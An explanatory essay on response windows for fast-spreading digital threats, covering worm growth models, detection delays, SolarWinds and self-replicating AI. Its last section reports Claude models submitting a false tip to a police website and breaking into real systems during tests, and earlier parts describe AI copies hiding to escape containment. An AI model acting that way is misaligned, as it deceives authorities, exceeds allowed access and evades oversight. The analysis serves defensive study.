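# Can human institutions respond in time to fast digital threats and self-spreading AI?

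## What a response window is

A response window is how long a response to a threat can take before it stops being useful. Human institutions respond in time if they act within that window. Some digital threats copy themselves from one computer to another and can grow faster than the people responsible for stopping them can meet, work out what is happening and agree on what to do. Security researchers have studied this problem in computer worms for more than two decades. It now extends to artificial intelligence (AI), since in experiments AI systems have installed working copies of themselves on other machines.

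A digital threat can spread much faster than institutions can respond. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that in January 2003 the Slammer worm doubled in size every 8.5 seconds and infected more than 90 per cent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Under NCSC Ireland's *National Cyber Emergency Plan* (2026), officials have one hour to convene the national coordination group after a cyber emergency is declared. That is six times as long as Slammer needed, and the hour starts only once somebody has noticed the attack, reported it and judged it serious enough to declare an emergency.

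### Worms, flaws and AI models

A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine without a person's help. Its doubling time is how long it takes for the number of affected machines to double. A worm often gets into a machine through a security flaw, called a vulnerability. The *vulnerability* entry from NIST, the US standards institute, covers weak procedures and internal controls as well as weak systems. Brooklyn College's *Information Security* definitions describe an exploit as a tool, usually software, that misuses a vulnerability to attack a system. A patch is a software update that closes a known flaw, and it protects only the machines whose owners install it.

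Attackers can also get in with a stolen credential, such as a password, access key or login token, and then look like a legitimate user. A patch does not help, because the software is working as designed. Someone has to find out which credential the attacker holds and cancel it. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), NIST's current guidance, gives the example of an attacker who obtains administrator credentials at a company that runs software for others. Such a theft also endangers the data of the company's customers.

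A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text how to continue a piece of writing, which also enables it to answer questions and write code. What it has learned is stored in its weights, the numerical parameters that define the model's behaviour (*Beyond the Binary*, 2026). Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. An AI agent is an AI system that can take actions, such as running commands or sending messages. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) treats this ability to act directly on other systems as the main difference between agents and earlier generative models.

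An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run without the developer's permission. Bengio and colleagues estimate that such models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the capability. They add that a release is irreversible and that users can remove the safeguards fairly easily. Open-weight models complicate the use of a kill switch, meaning a feature or action that halts every copy of a program at once. A company that hosts a model on its own computers can cut off an agent that depends on it, but not an agent that has its own copy of an open-weight model.

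An AI agent self-replicates when it installs a working copy of a model and its supporting software on another machine. An AI worm uses a language model to choose its attack on each machine as it spreads. Older worms typically carry one or a few exploits, so a single patch or filter may stop every copy, but defenders cannot count on that with an AI worm.

### The response chain

Getting from the first sign of a threat to control over it takes five steps: detection, diagnosis, decision, containment and recovery. Official guidance divides the work slightly differently. Nelson and colleagues use three headings, detect, respond and recover. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026), a framework for AI systems operating outside anyone's control, lists detection, verification, containment, neutralisation of the threat and recovery. Neither treats the decision as a separate step,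 but it should be one when the subject is speed, because the person who understands the threat often lacks the power to shut something down.

| Step | What has to happen | Who usually acts |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Someone notices that something is wrong | Monitoring staff, hired security firms, internet and cloud providers |
| Diagnosis | Specialists establish what the threat is and how it spreads | Incident handlers, software makers, national response teams |
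| Decision | Someone with authority chooses a measure and accepts its cost | Company leadership; in a national emergency, officials, regulators and ministers |
| Containment | Further spread stops | Network operators, affected organisations, software makers |
| Recovery | Services return and staff repair or rebuild machines | Affected organisations and their contractors |

Schneier argued in *The Speed of Security* (2003) that firewalls and intrusion detection systems are only sensors, and that trained staff have to watch them around the clock to detect attacks. Dwell time is the time an intruder spends inside a network before anyone notices. Nelson and colleagues observe that a cloud or internet provider may spot an attack sooner than any single customer would, because it can compare events across all its customers.

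Authority is more scattered. Incident handlers can usually limit damage on their own initiative, but leadership may keep the power to shut down or rebuild a critical service. In Ireland, the victim organisation runs its own response at first, and the national centre may, for example, ask an operator to isolate its network. If an emergency brings in the coordination group, the group still needs another department's agreement to take a decision that the law assigns to that department. If members cannot reach consensus, the chair refers the matter to ministers.

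The European Union adds another layer for incidents that overwhelm one member state or hit several. Under the Council of the European Union's *Council Recommendation on an EU blueprint for cyber crisis management* (2025), national response teams exchange technical findings, a network of crisis authorities assesses the consequences and proposes measures, and ministers coordinate the political response in the Council. A member state may also call on a common reserve of incident response services, which should deploy within 24 hours of the request.

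The steps can overlap. Staff can disconnect a machine before they know what is wrong with it. Pre-authorised actions are approved before an incident, so people or machines may take them at once, which removes most of the decision step. Recovery is the slowest part. In 2012, when NIST issued the previous version of its guidance, organisations usually finished response and recovery within a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, according to Nelson and colleagues.

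### The test of success

Response time runs from the start of the threat until containment takes effect. It leaves out recovery, since a threat that has stopped spreading is contained even if thousands of machines still need repair. The response window starts at the same moment and ends when the available measures can no longer prevent a stated level of harm. A response succeeds only if

*detection + diagnosis + decision + containment < response window*.

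The response window and the response time both start when the threat begins, not when someone discovers it. A team that contains an attack two hours after the first alarm has a response time of two hours only if the alarm went off as soon as the attack began.

The security writer Winn Schwartau expressed the same idea as a formula for fixed defences, P > D + R, which means that the time a barrier holds must exceed the time to detect the attack plus the time to react. In his example, a jewellery shop's alarm takes one second to go off and the police take two minutes to arrive, so thieves who meet no barrier have 121 seconds to steal. The owner can close this gap with stronger glass or faster police.

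A slow response can cancel the benefit of fast detection, as a 2014 hijacking shows. *When to Invest in Security* (Farhang and Grossklags, 2017) describes how the co-pilot of an Ethiopian Airlines flight told ground control about the hijacking, which cut the detection time to almost nothing. The plane landed in Geneva at 6:02 a.m., but the Swiss Air Force, which might have escorted it, did not operate before 8 a.m.

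Farhang and Grossklags also turned Schwartau's rule into a mathematical game over a single system. An attacker strikes at regular intervals of length *a*, and the defender checks the system at intervals of length *c*, needs time *d* to detect a compromise and then time *r* to reset the system. Provided the checks are frequent enough, the defender controls the system for this share of the time:

*1 − (c/2 + d + r) / a*

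The term *c*/2 is the average wait until the next check, and it hurts the defender exactly as much as an equal delay in detection or repair. The formula does not depend on the strength of the barrier. The model also leaves out spreading, which makes the wait far more harmful. If staff check their logs once a day, a threat goes unseen for twelve hours on average, and one that doubles every hour can grow from a single machine to about 4,000 in that time.

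### Different harms, different windows

The length of a response window depends on which harm the response is meant to prevent. For the first victim, the window is practically zero, because only measures already in place, such as an installed patch, can protect that machine.

For a larger number of victims, the doubling time gives a rough window. An infection grows from one machine to a thousand in about ten doublings. That takes about 85 seconds at Slammer's initial rate, ten hours if the doubling time is one hour, and ten days if it is one day. Growing from a thousand machines to a million takes only another ten doublings, so a government willing to tolerate a thousand times as much damage only doubles its window. If an attacker starts from a hundred machines instead of one, little more than three doublings remain before the thousandth is infected. These estimates assume steady exponential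 growth, but real worms slow down as they run out of new targets or network capacity.

The longer a containment measure takes to work, the earlier someone must decide to use it. Suppose the number of affected machines doubles every hour and a network filter needs three hours to take effect. To keep the total below a thousand, someone must order the filter while fewer than 125 machines are affected. The incident may look minor then, and the people with authority may not yet have heard of it.

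A permanent foothold is a different sort of harm, because the number of machines hardly matters. Gruetzemacher separates cases in which regaining control of an AI system would be extremely costly from cases in which it would be impossible, and warns that a contained system might leave dormant copies on scattered devices and restart when the containment is lifted. On this account, the window closes when the first copy reaches a place responders cannot find or access, which might be the tenth machine or the ten-thousandth. Gruetzemacher adds that some losses of control could unfold faster than people can decide. The paper is a planning framework and reports no measured case, so it helps define this window but doesn't show how long it would be.

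For data theft, the response window closes when the files leave. Farhang and Grossklags found only five public records that gave an exact figure for when this happened. Four of them also had a usable discovery time, and in all four the data had gone before the victim noticed anything. The window had therefore closed before the response chain began. In one case the theft took two days and the discovery fifteen. Five records are too few to show much about thefts in general.

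### What the historical record leaves out

Nearly everything known about response times comes from past incidents, but people remember and study the attacks that spread furthest or caused the most visible trouble. A worm that a filter stopped at its tenth machine may be recorded only in a log file, if at all. Anyone who judged institutions only by famous cases would therefore underestimate how often they succeed.

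Quiet attacks cause an error in the other direction. Threats that nobody detects have no recorded response time, so averages over the known cases make detection look faster than it is. Slammer drew attention because its own traffic choked networks. Moore, Paxson and colleagues argued in *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003) that if it had stopped spreading after ten minutes, defenders would probably have needed hours or days to identify it and might never have found many of the infected machines. Neither error has a simple correction, because nobody can count the missing cases of either sort.

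Even recorded incidents seldom have good timings. Farhang and Grossklags searched a public database of 5,856 disclosed breaches and found 1,795 that involved hacking or malicious software. Only 150 of these gave an exact time to discovery, and only 59 gave an exact time to containment. Some of the figures are impossible. Both times are supposed to be measured from the first compromise, yet one entry from July 2013 gives six months to discovery and eight days to containment. Farhang and Grossklags suspect that many organisations counted containment from the day they found the problem, which would make their responses look much shorter than they were.

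Controlled tests avoid part of this difficulty, because researchers can time every incident they set up, including those that end at once. *AIR* (2026) tested a system that handles incidents caused by AI agents, and measured separately how long the software took to recognise an incident, to contain and repair it, and to write a rule to prevent a recurrence. Recognition took a small fraction of the agent's running time, while containment and repair typically took about as long as the agent's work. Software carried out those steps, so the timings include no delay for finding the right official or waiting for approval.

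## How fast computer worms have spread

Internet-wide worms have better timing records than most digital threats. The big worms of the early 2000s picked internet addresses at random, so they also sent traffic to addresses that no machine was using. Researchers who monitored large blocks of unused addresses could spot an infected machine soon after it began to spread the worm. One monitor, at the University of California, San Diego, covered about 1/256 of all internet addresses. Its counts closely follow a simple equation in the early hours of an outbreak, and that equation also gives a rough deadline for any response.

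### The growth equation

*How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* (Staniford, Paxson and Weaver, 2002) builds the equation from three quantities. *N* is the number of vulnerable machines, and *a* is the share of them infected at time *t*. *β* is the number of vulnerable machines that one infected machine finds and infects per hour at the start, when almost none are infected yet.

At any moment there are *N a* infected machines. At first each of them infects *β* others per hour. Later, some of the machines it reaches already have the worm, and only the remaining share, 1 − *a*, counts as new. Its rate falls to *β*(1 − *a*). Over a short time *dt*, the number of new infections is therefore

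*N da = (N a) × β(1 − a) × dt*

and dividing both sides by *N dt* gives

*da/dt = β a (1 − a)*

This is the logistic equation, which epidemiologists had long used for diseases. Its solution is

*a = e^(β(t − T)) / (1 + e^(β(t − T)))*

where *T* is the time at which half the vulnerable machines carry the worm.

Early in the outbreak *a* is tiny and 1 − *a* is close to 1, so the growth is exponential and

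*doubling time = (ln 2) / β ≈ 0.69 / β*

Growth slows as the worm runs out of clean machines, which gives the curve its S shape. If the outbreak starts from a single machine, the time to reach half of the vulnerable machines is almost exactly

*(ln N) / β*

The worm takes a further (ln 9)/*β*, or about 2.2/*β*, to go from infecting half the machines to infecting 90 per cent. In *Peer to Peer Networks for Defense Against Internet Worms*, Shakkottai and Srikant use (ln *N*)/*β* as a deadline for countermeasures, because a patching scheme that has not reached most machines by then is practically useless.

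The derivation assumes that *N* is fixed, that every infected machine has the same *β*, and that no machine is repaired. None of these assumptions is quite true of a real outbreak, and the errors grow as the outbreak goes on.

### Code Red, 2001

The Code Red worm exploited a flaw in Microsoft's IIS web server software. The security company eEye published the flaw on 18 June 2001, and Microsoft released a patch eight days later. The first version of Code Red appeared on about 12 July. Because of a mistake in its random number generator, every copy worked through the same lists of addresses, and new copies mostly tried machines that earlier copies had already tried. The worm therefore grew linearly instead of exponentially and never infected many machines. A corrected version began to spread at about 10:00 UTC on 19 July.

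Staniford and colleagues fitted their equation to the worm traffic arriving at one site, and found a *β* of 1.8 per hour. About 360,000 machines caught the worm, so the formulas give:

- a doubling time of 0.69/1.8 hours, or about 23 minutes
- a time to the halfway point of 12.8/1.8, or about 7 hours
- another 1.2 hours to reach 90 per cent.

The worm's measured spread was close to this. Moore and Shannon (2001), in *The Spread of the Code-Red Worm (CRv2)*, found exponential growth from 11:00 to 16:30 UTC. The curve fitted by Staniford and colleagues reaches its halfway point at 16:54, just under seven hours after the start, when the equation predicts about 2,700 new infections a minute. Moore and Shannon recorded a peak of just over 2,000 a minute, but their main monitor stopped receiving the worm's traffic at 16:30, when a campus router began to block it. By midnight they had counted 359,104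 infected machines.

The simple equation fits the later hours less well. It predicts that about 98 per cent of vulnerable machines would be infected by 19:00, but Zou, Gong and Towsley (2002), in *Code Red Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis*, put the figure at roughly 60 per cent. They note that worm traffic fell during the last few hours before midnight, which cannot happen in a model where no machine recovers. Their own model matches the decline and accounts for people patching, filtering or disconnecting machines during the day, as well as network congestion that slowed the worm's search. If they are right, human responders saved many servers on 19 July, but only after the worm had finished most of its exponential growth.

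Code Red stopped spreading at midnight because its author had programmed it to switch to attacking the White House website. It survived on infected machines with inaccurate clocks until 1 August, when its program allowed it to spread again. Staniford and colleagues found that *β* was then only 0.7 per hour, a doubling time of about an hour. The code had not changed, so they concluded that the number of vulnerable servers had dropped to a little under 40 per cent of the July figure. Moore, Shannon and claffy, in *Code-Red*, counted about 275,000 infected addresses on 1 August, over three quarters of the July total, which suggests that fewer owners had patched than Staniford and colleagues' estimate implies. Both results fit the idea that patching also protects unpatched machines, because the worm takes longer to find each one when fewer are left.

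Some accounts give Code Red a doubling time of 37 minutes instead of 23. The 37-minute figure appears in the 2003 analysis of Slammer by Moore and colleagues. A small part of the gap comes from a different fit to the data. Moore, Shannon and claffy compared their counts with a curve whose rate was apparently 1.6 per hour, which gives a doubling time of 26 minutes.

The rest is probably an error in the formula. Dividing one hour by 1.6 gives 37.5 minutes, but 1/*β* is the average time an infected machine takes to infect another. The total doubles sooner because the new machines start infecting others straight away. After 1/*β*, it has grown about 2.7 times. The Slammer analysis makes the same substitution elsewhere, equating seven infections per minute with a doubling time of 8.5 seconds. Seven per minute is one every 8.6 seconds, which gives a doubling time of 5.9 seconds.

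### Slammer, 2003

This raises the question of which Slammer figure to believe, the 8.5 seconds or the seven infections per minute. A separate estimate is possible, because for a worm that searches at random

*β = addresses tried per second × (N / total number of addresses)*

The internet had about 4.3 billion possible addresses. Moore and colleagues found that each infected machine tried about 4,000 of them per second in the early phase, and that at least 75,000 machines were vulnerable. These numbers give a *β* of about 4.2 per minute and a doubling time of 10 seconds. More vulnerable machines would shorten the doubling time slightly, so the published 8.5 seconds looks about right, but the seven infections per minute looks too high.

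Slammer spread this fast because it was small. Code Red had to open a connection to each address and wait for an answer before it could send its roughly 4,000 bytes, and most random addresses never answer. According to Zou and colleagues, Code Red made 99 attempts at a time and gave up on each after 21 seconds, which works out at about five new addresses per second. Slammer fitted into a single packet of 404 bytes, which both searched for a victim and infected it. The worm did not need a reply, so an infected machine could send copies as fast as its internet connection allowed. The fastest machine that Moore and colleagues observed sent 26,000 copies per second.

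Slammer tried around 800 times as many addresses per second as Code Red. It had only about a fifth as many vulnerable machines to find, so it found them about 160 times as fast.

Limited network capacity then slowed Slammer. With a doubling time of 8.5 seconds, the growth equation predicts that the worm would reach 90 per cent of its targets in under three minutes, but it took up to ten. Moore and colleagues found that its total traffic levelled off after about three minutes at 55 million packets per second. If 75,000 machines had all kept sending at the early average rate, the total would have been 300 million. Infected machines at the same site shared one connection, and once one copy of the worm had filled it, a second added almost no traffic. Some networks also failed under the load.

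The Slammer worm started spreading shortly before 05:30 UTC on a Saturday. Many sites were filtering its traffic within an hour, but even the earliest filters came after it had infected almost every vulnerable machine. A patch for the flaw it exploited had been available for about six months.

### Witty, 2004

The formula for *β* suggests that rare software should be fairly safe, since a random search seldom finds it, but a fast enough search cancels this protection. The Witty worm searched fast enough to spread through firewall products made by Internet Security Systems. Shannon and Moore (2004), in *The Spread of the Witty Worm*, estimated that only about 12,000 machines were vulnerable, or roughly one address in 360,000. Witty infected most of them in 45 minutes, while a worm searching at Code Red's pace would have needed more than half a day to double in such a small population.

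Like Slammer, the Witty worm sent single packets without waiting for replies. Each infected machine sent an average of 970 per second during the peak, which implies a doubling time of about four minutes. *Exploiting Underlying Structure for Detailed Reconstruction of an Internet-scale Event* (Kumar, Paxson and Weaver, 2005) puts the total traffic at little more than a third of Shannon and Moore's figure, which would lengthen the doubling time to about 12 minutes. The four-minute estimate is more plausible, because the slower growth could not have reached most of the machines in the time observed.

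Witty also had a head start. Shannon and Moore saw 110 infected machines in the first ten seconds and 160 after thirty, far too many for a random search to have found. They thought the attacker had either prepared a list of targets or already controlled the machines. Kumar and colleagues favoured the list, because most of the early victims were at a single US military site and their traffic showed they were running the ordinary worm. If infections double every four minutes, starting from 160 machines instead of one saves about half an hour. Kumar and colleagues also found that a flaw in the worm's random number generator kept it from reaching about 10 per cent of the vulnerable machines.

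Defenders had almost no time to prepare for the Witty worm. eEye and Internet Security Systems announced the flaw on 18 March 2004, along with updated software, and the worm began to spread the next evening. Shannon and Moore called this the shortest known gap between the disclosure of a flaw and a worm that exploited it. Witty infected computers whose owners had installed a firewall, and it gradually overwrote their hard drives. Half of the infected machines had stopped transmitting within twelve hours, which Shannon and Moore thought was mainly because the worm had crashed them.

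| | Code Red | Slammer | Witty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable machines | About 360,000 | At least 75,000 | About 12,000 |
| From public disclosure to outbreak | 31 days | About six months | One day |
| Addresses tried per second by each machine | About 5 | About 4,000 | Up to 970 on average |
| Doubling time | 23 minutes | 8.5 seconds | About 4 minutes |
| Spread | Half in about 7 hours | 90 per cent within 10 minutes | Most in 45 minutes |
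| Main limit on speed | Waiting for replies | Network capacity | Network capacity |

The doubling times for Code Red and Witty in the table come from the formulas above, as does Code Red's search rate.

### What sets the speed

Most addresses that a worm tries at random have no vulnerable server. Even Code Red, which had the most targets, found one at only about one address in 12,000. A worm that chooses addresses better can therefore spread faster without sending more traffic. Code Red II, an unrelated worm released in August 2001, favoured addresses close to the machine it was on, where similar software was more likely. Nimda, released a month later, spread by email, shared folders and infected websites as well as by direct attack. At one Californian laboratory, its traffic rose from almost nothing to nearly 100 attempts per second in half an hour.

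A worm spreads most slowly at the beginning of an outbreak, and a prepared list of targets shortens that stage. At Code Red's rate, the first 10,000 infections take about five of the seven hours needed to reach the halfway point. Staniford and colleagues predicted in 2002 that a worm with a partial list could infect most of its targets in a few minutes to an hour, and that one with a complete list could do it in tens of seconds. Five months later, Slammer came close to the lower end of the range predicted for a partial list, without using a list.

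A larger *N* gives the worm more machines to infect, which raises ln *N*, but it also makes each attempt more likely to succeed, which raises *β* in direct proportion. The second effect is much stronger. If ten times as many machines run the flawed software, a randomly searching worm infects all of them in much less time than it would need to infect the smaller number.

Time per infection matters too, although the simple equation leaves it out. Suppose a newly infected machine needs a time *τ* before it can infect others. New infections then come only from machines that caught the worm at least *τ* ago, and the early growth rate *r* is no longer equal to *β* but solves

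*r = β e^(−rτ)*

With Code Red's *β* and a one-hour delay, *r* is about 0.8 per hour and the doubling time rises from 23 to 52 minutes. Slammer's delay was close to zero. The delay could be much longer for an AI worm that has to copy a large model to each new machine.

Bandwidth limits how fast a worm can spread. Nimda was about 60,000 bytes long, so a connection that could carry one copy of it could carry about 150 copies of Slammer in the same time. But very small worms can fill the network so quickly that they obstruct their own spread.

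### Why such worms became rarer

Internet-wide outbreaks of this kind became less common after the mid-2000s, though they still occurred, as with WannaCry in 2017. One likely cause of the decline is Service Pack 2 for Windows XP, which Microsoft released in 2004. This update turned on a firewall by default, which blocked most unrequested connections from outside, so a worm searching the internet could no longer reach flawed software even if it was still on the machine. In the growth equation, this lowers *N*, and *β* with it. If firewalls had hidden nine out of ten of Code Red's targets, its doubling time would have risen from 23 minutes to nearly four hours.

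Indirect evidence also suggests that the firewall helped. eWeek's *The End of the Worm Era* cites figures from Microsoft's malware removal tool for March 2006, when 3 per cent of disinfections were on machines with Service Pack 2 and 63 per cent were on older versions of XP. These are shares of all disinfections, not infection rates, so they partly reflect how many people used each version. But nearly all new PCs had come with Service Pack 2 for some time by then, so a shortage of such machines is unlikely to explain a gap this large. In eWeek's *Sasser*, Microsoft also credits automatic updates and greater public awareness, though the company had an interest in saying so.

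Outbreaks became less common because a typical worm could no longer spread as far, even though more worms were being written. According to CRN's *Symantec*, a report by the security firm Symantec found a dramatic increase in the number of worms written for Windows, but also a sudden drop in scanning by networks of hijacked computers, which the firm linked to Service Pack 2.

Attackers also had less reason to want a global outbreak. Schneier on Security's *Attack Trends* describes how, by 2004 and 2005, they were making money from networks of hacked machines, which they sold to spammers or used to extort companies. A worm that knocks out networks around the world draws attention to every machine it infects and earns its author nothing, as the security company Kaspersky's *Where have all those malware epidemics gone?* points out about Slammer. Shannon and Moore warned in 2004 that networks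 of hacked machines were a greater menace than worms, because they were stealthier and the attackers controlling them could give them new tasks at any time.

Worms that bypass firewalls remain a threat. Ankura (2026) describes Miasma, a worm active in 2026 that steals software developers' credentials and uses them to put malicious code into repositories that other developers trust. A firewall that blocks unrequested connections does little to stop it, because the next victims download the code themselves.

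## How long it takes to notice an attack

Worms like Slammer were easy to notice because they flooded networks with traffic. Most attackers today try to stay hidden, so detection takes up more of the response time. In the intrusions that the security company Mandiant investigated in 2025, attackers were present for a median of 14 days before anyone detected them, according to its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026).

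### From sensor to person

Detection usually has three stages. A sensor records activity, such as logins, network traffic or the programs running on a computer. Software filters these records and raises an alert when something resembles a known attack or departs from normal behaviour. A person then judges whether the alert indicates a real attack. Each stage can delay detection by hours or months.

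Espionage groups target routers and the gateways that staff use to connect from outside, because these devices usually can't run the monitoring software found on ordinary computers (Kutscher, 2026, *M-Trends 2026*). Mandiant found that intruders using BRICKSTORM, a malicious program suited to such devices, went unnoticed for an average of 393 days. Many organisations keep logs for only 90 days, so by the time they find an intruder like this they have no record of how it got in.

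An alert may arrive when nobody is on duty. A team that works from nine to five on weekdays is present for 40 of the week's 168 hours. An alert arriving at a random moment waits about 15 hours on average before anyone reads it, mostly because of weekends. Keeping one person on watch at all times takes more than four full-time staff, even before allowing for holidays and sick leave.

Analysts may also mistake a serious alert for a routine one. Criminal groups often get into a network through a fake browser update or a malicious advertisement, which looks like a minor infection. They then pass their access to a second group, which may install ransomware, a program that locks the victim's files until someone pays. Mandiant found that the median time between the first group's entry and the second group's access fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group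 now often installs the second group's tools immediately. The second group may wait before using those tools, so serious damage may come later. But an analyst who puts off a minor alert for a few hours can no longer assume that the second group doesn't have access yet.

Mandiant therefore advises security teams to give routine malware alerts high priority. Few teams can do this for every alert, because they receive too many and most are false alarms.

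### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a company's sensors record a million events a day, and ten of them belong to an attack. The filter is very accurate. It flags 99 per cent of the malicious events and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones. On an average day it produces:

- 10 × 0.99, or about 10 true alarms
- 999,990 × 0.001, or about 1,000 false alarms.

Only about one alarm in a hundred is real, although the filter classifies 99.9 per cent of events correctly. In general,

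*share of alarms that are real = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)*

where *p* is the share of events that are malicious, *s* is the share of malicious events that the filter flags, and *f* is the share of harmless events that it flags by mistake. When attacks are rare, the result depends mostly on how *f* compares with *p*. Raising *s* to 100 per cent would add one true alarm every ten days. To make half of the alarms real, the company would have to cut *f* from one in a thousand to about one in 100,000.

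If each alarm takes ten minutes to check, a day's alarms would keep 21 people busy for an eight-hour shift. A smaller team has to let the queue grow or dismiss alarms at a glance. Dismissing them is usually correct, so the habit is hard to break. Missed alerts also contributed to the July 2026 incident at the AI companies OpenAI and Hugging Face.

One remedy is to raise an alarm only when two filters that use different evidence both flag the same event. If their errors are independent, the company in the example would get about one false alarm a day and still catch nearly all the malicious events, so about nine alarms in ten would be real. Mandiant recommends combining signals in a similar way. In practice the errors often coincide. For example, an unusual but legitimate software update might set off both filters. The second piece of evidence also takes time to arrive, and a fast threat keeps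 spreading while the team waits for it.

### What the annual reports measure

Mandiant's dwell times come from targeted attacks that its own staff investigated. Investigators estimate when the intruder first got in and count the days until the victim noticed or someone else told them.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Median dwell time | 11 days | 14 days |
| Victim noticed first | 43 per cent | 52 per cent |
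| An outside organisation told the victim | 43 per cent | 34 per cent |
| The attacker told the victim | 14 per cent | 14 per cent |

The longer median doesn't necessarily mean detection got worse. Mandiant attributes the rise largely to espionage and to North Koreans who get hired as remote IT workers under false identities. Both kinds of case had a median dwell time of 122 days. Victims also noticed more of the intrusions on their own in 2025 than in 2024.

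Ransomware shortens the median dwell time because the attackers often reveal themselves. They did so in 44 per cent of ransomware cases, usually because they wanted money, so the end date of those intrusions did not depend on the victim's sensors. Missing logs may also make some dwell times look shorter than they were, because investigators can only date an intrusion from the evidence that survives.

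CrowdStrike, another security company, measures how quickly an intruder moves from the first machine to others on the same network, which it calls the breakout time. Its 2026 *Global Threat Report* gives an average of 29 minutes for criminal intrusions in 2025, down from 48 minutes in 2024. CrowdStrike and Mandiant studied different cases, but that is unlikely to explain a gap between half an hour and two weeks, so many intruders have probably spread through a network long before anyone notices them.

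Verizon's annual *Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) also uses 2025 data and covers far more cases. ThaiCERT's *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026) puts the total at more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries. Verizon's headline findings concern how attackers get in, not how long they stay. Verizon found that 31 per cent of breaches began with an exploited software flaw, close to Mandiant's figure of 32 per cent. This suggests that attackers reach Mandiant's clients in fairly typical ways, though those clients could still differ in how fast they notice an attack.

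All three companies sell security services and benefit when customers worry about intruders, which is a reason to treat their findings with caution. But some of Mandiant's findings don't serve this interest. It reported that victims had become better at noticing intrusions themselves, and that most successful intrusions in 2025 still came from ordinary human and system failures rather than AI.

### Fast threats and quiet ones

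Attackers face a trade-off between speed and stealth. A worm searching at random would reach the San Diego monitor of unused addresses about once every 256 attempts. A machine infected with Slammer would do so in less than a tenth of a second, and one infected with Code Red in about 50 seconds. An intruder who tried one random address an hour would take about 11 days, and one who used only the victim's existing connections would never appear on the monitor.

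Slammer was easy to notice, but it spread faster than anyone could react. A quiet intruder who stays in one network gives defenders much more time. A threat that spreads steadily without drawing much attention is harder to deal with. If it doubled every day and nobody noticed it for 14 days, it would spread from one machine to about 16,000.

This calculation is probably too pessimistic, because dwell time describes a single victim and a spreading threat has many, any of whom might raise the alarm. Suppose a hundred organisations are infected at once, and each has an even chance of noticing within 14 days. If their chances are independent and stay constant, there is an even chance that at least one will notice within three and a half hours. By comparison, public health agencies aim to detect a new outbreak within seven days. However, the organisations' chances of noticing are not always independent.

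### SolarWinds, 2020

SolarWinds, a Texas company, makes Orion, a program that large organisations use to monitor their networks. By September 2019 intruders were inside the company's systems. The US government later identified them as Russia's foreign intelligence service. They hid a backdoor, a secret way into a computer system, in an Orion update that customers began to receive in late March 2020.

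Up to 18,000 customers installed the update. The backdoor stayed inactive for up to two weeks on each new machine, and its messages then looked like Orion's normal traffic. The intruders exploited only about a hundred companies and nine federal agencies, so there were fewer places where anyone might notice them.

Several organizations noticed signs of the SolarWinds attack, but each investigated its own case and nobody connected them. Kim Zetter reported in *Wired* in 2023 that the US Justice Department had seen unusual traffic from a server running a trial copy of Orion in late May 2020. The department brought in Mandiant and Microsoft and contacted SolarWinds, whose engineers found no flaw in their code. The discussions with SolarWinds ended in July without an answer, and the department bought Orion the following month. Two other security companies, Volexity and Palo Alto Networks, traced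 suspicious activity to Orion servers that year.

The discovery began with a minor alert in November 2020 at FireEye, the security company that then owned Mandiant. Someone had registered a second phone for login checks on an employee's account. Security staff contacted the employee, who said the phone wasn't theirs. Investigators traced the intrusion to an Orion server, analyzed the software's code and found the backdoor. FireEye told SolarWinds on 12 December and published its findings the next day, about eight and a half months after the first customers received the update.

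Attackers had exploited about a hundred organisations, yet for months none of these organisations identified the backdoor. They all trusted the same update and the same disguise worked on all of them, so their chances of noticing it were not independent. FireEye found the backdoor partly because it could test its alert quickly by asking the employee. The Justice Department had no such test for strange traffic from a program it had good reason to trust.

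### Anthropic's October 2026 report

In 2026, Anthropic's Claude AI models took unintended actions on real websites, and these went unnoticed for weeks or months. At 11:27 p.m. on Saturday 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. It was running an automated test in which it made up example tasks for randomly chosen webpages and carried them out. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes the message, in which the model claimed to remember seeing someone who matched the description. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* notes that the page described no suspect. The model's instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms.

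The police website marked the tip as spam, so it never reached investigators. This prevented harm, but it also left the police with no reason to look at the message. The department found it in its records only after Anthropic contacted them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026).

Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* reports that the company then stopped the automated test. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, and the department called the delay of more than two months "unacceptable".

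Anthropic keeps transcripts of what its models do, but it had not been searching them for this kind of behaviour. On 23 July, five days after the false tip, it began a review to find cases in which Claude had reached the internet during cybersecurity tests. It found some that day and immediately stopped all its cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that a scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real systems. In all three, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given it access.

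The scan had missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic noticed this in August, while gathering material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It found a fourth break-in, from January, and then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2 per cent, for signs of internet access. Claude then reviewed those and found the same four incidents, but no others as serious.

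One person could not have done this search alone. At one minute per transcript, reading the 9.2 million flagged transcripts would take more than 70 working years. The first stage looked for internet access rather than misconduct, so the flagged transcripts were not strictly false alarms, but they created the same burden. Anthropic also used one of its own models to judge the behaviour of others, and the models could share blind spots.

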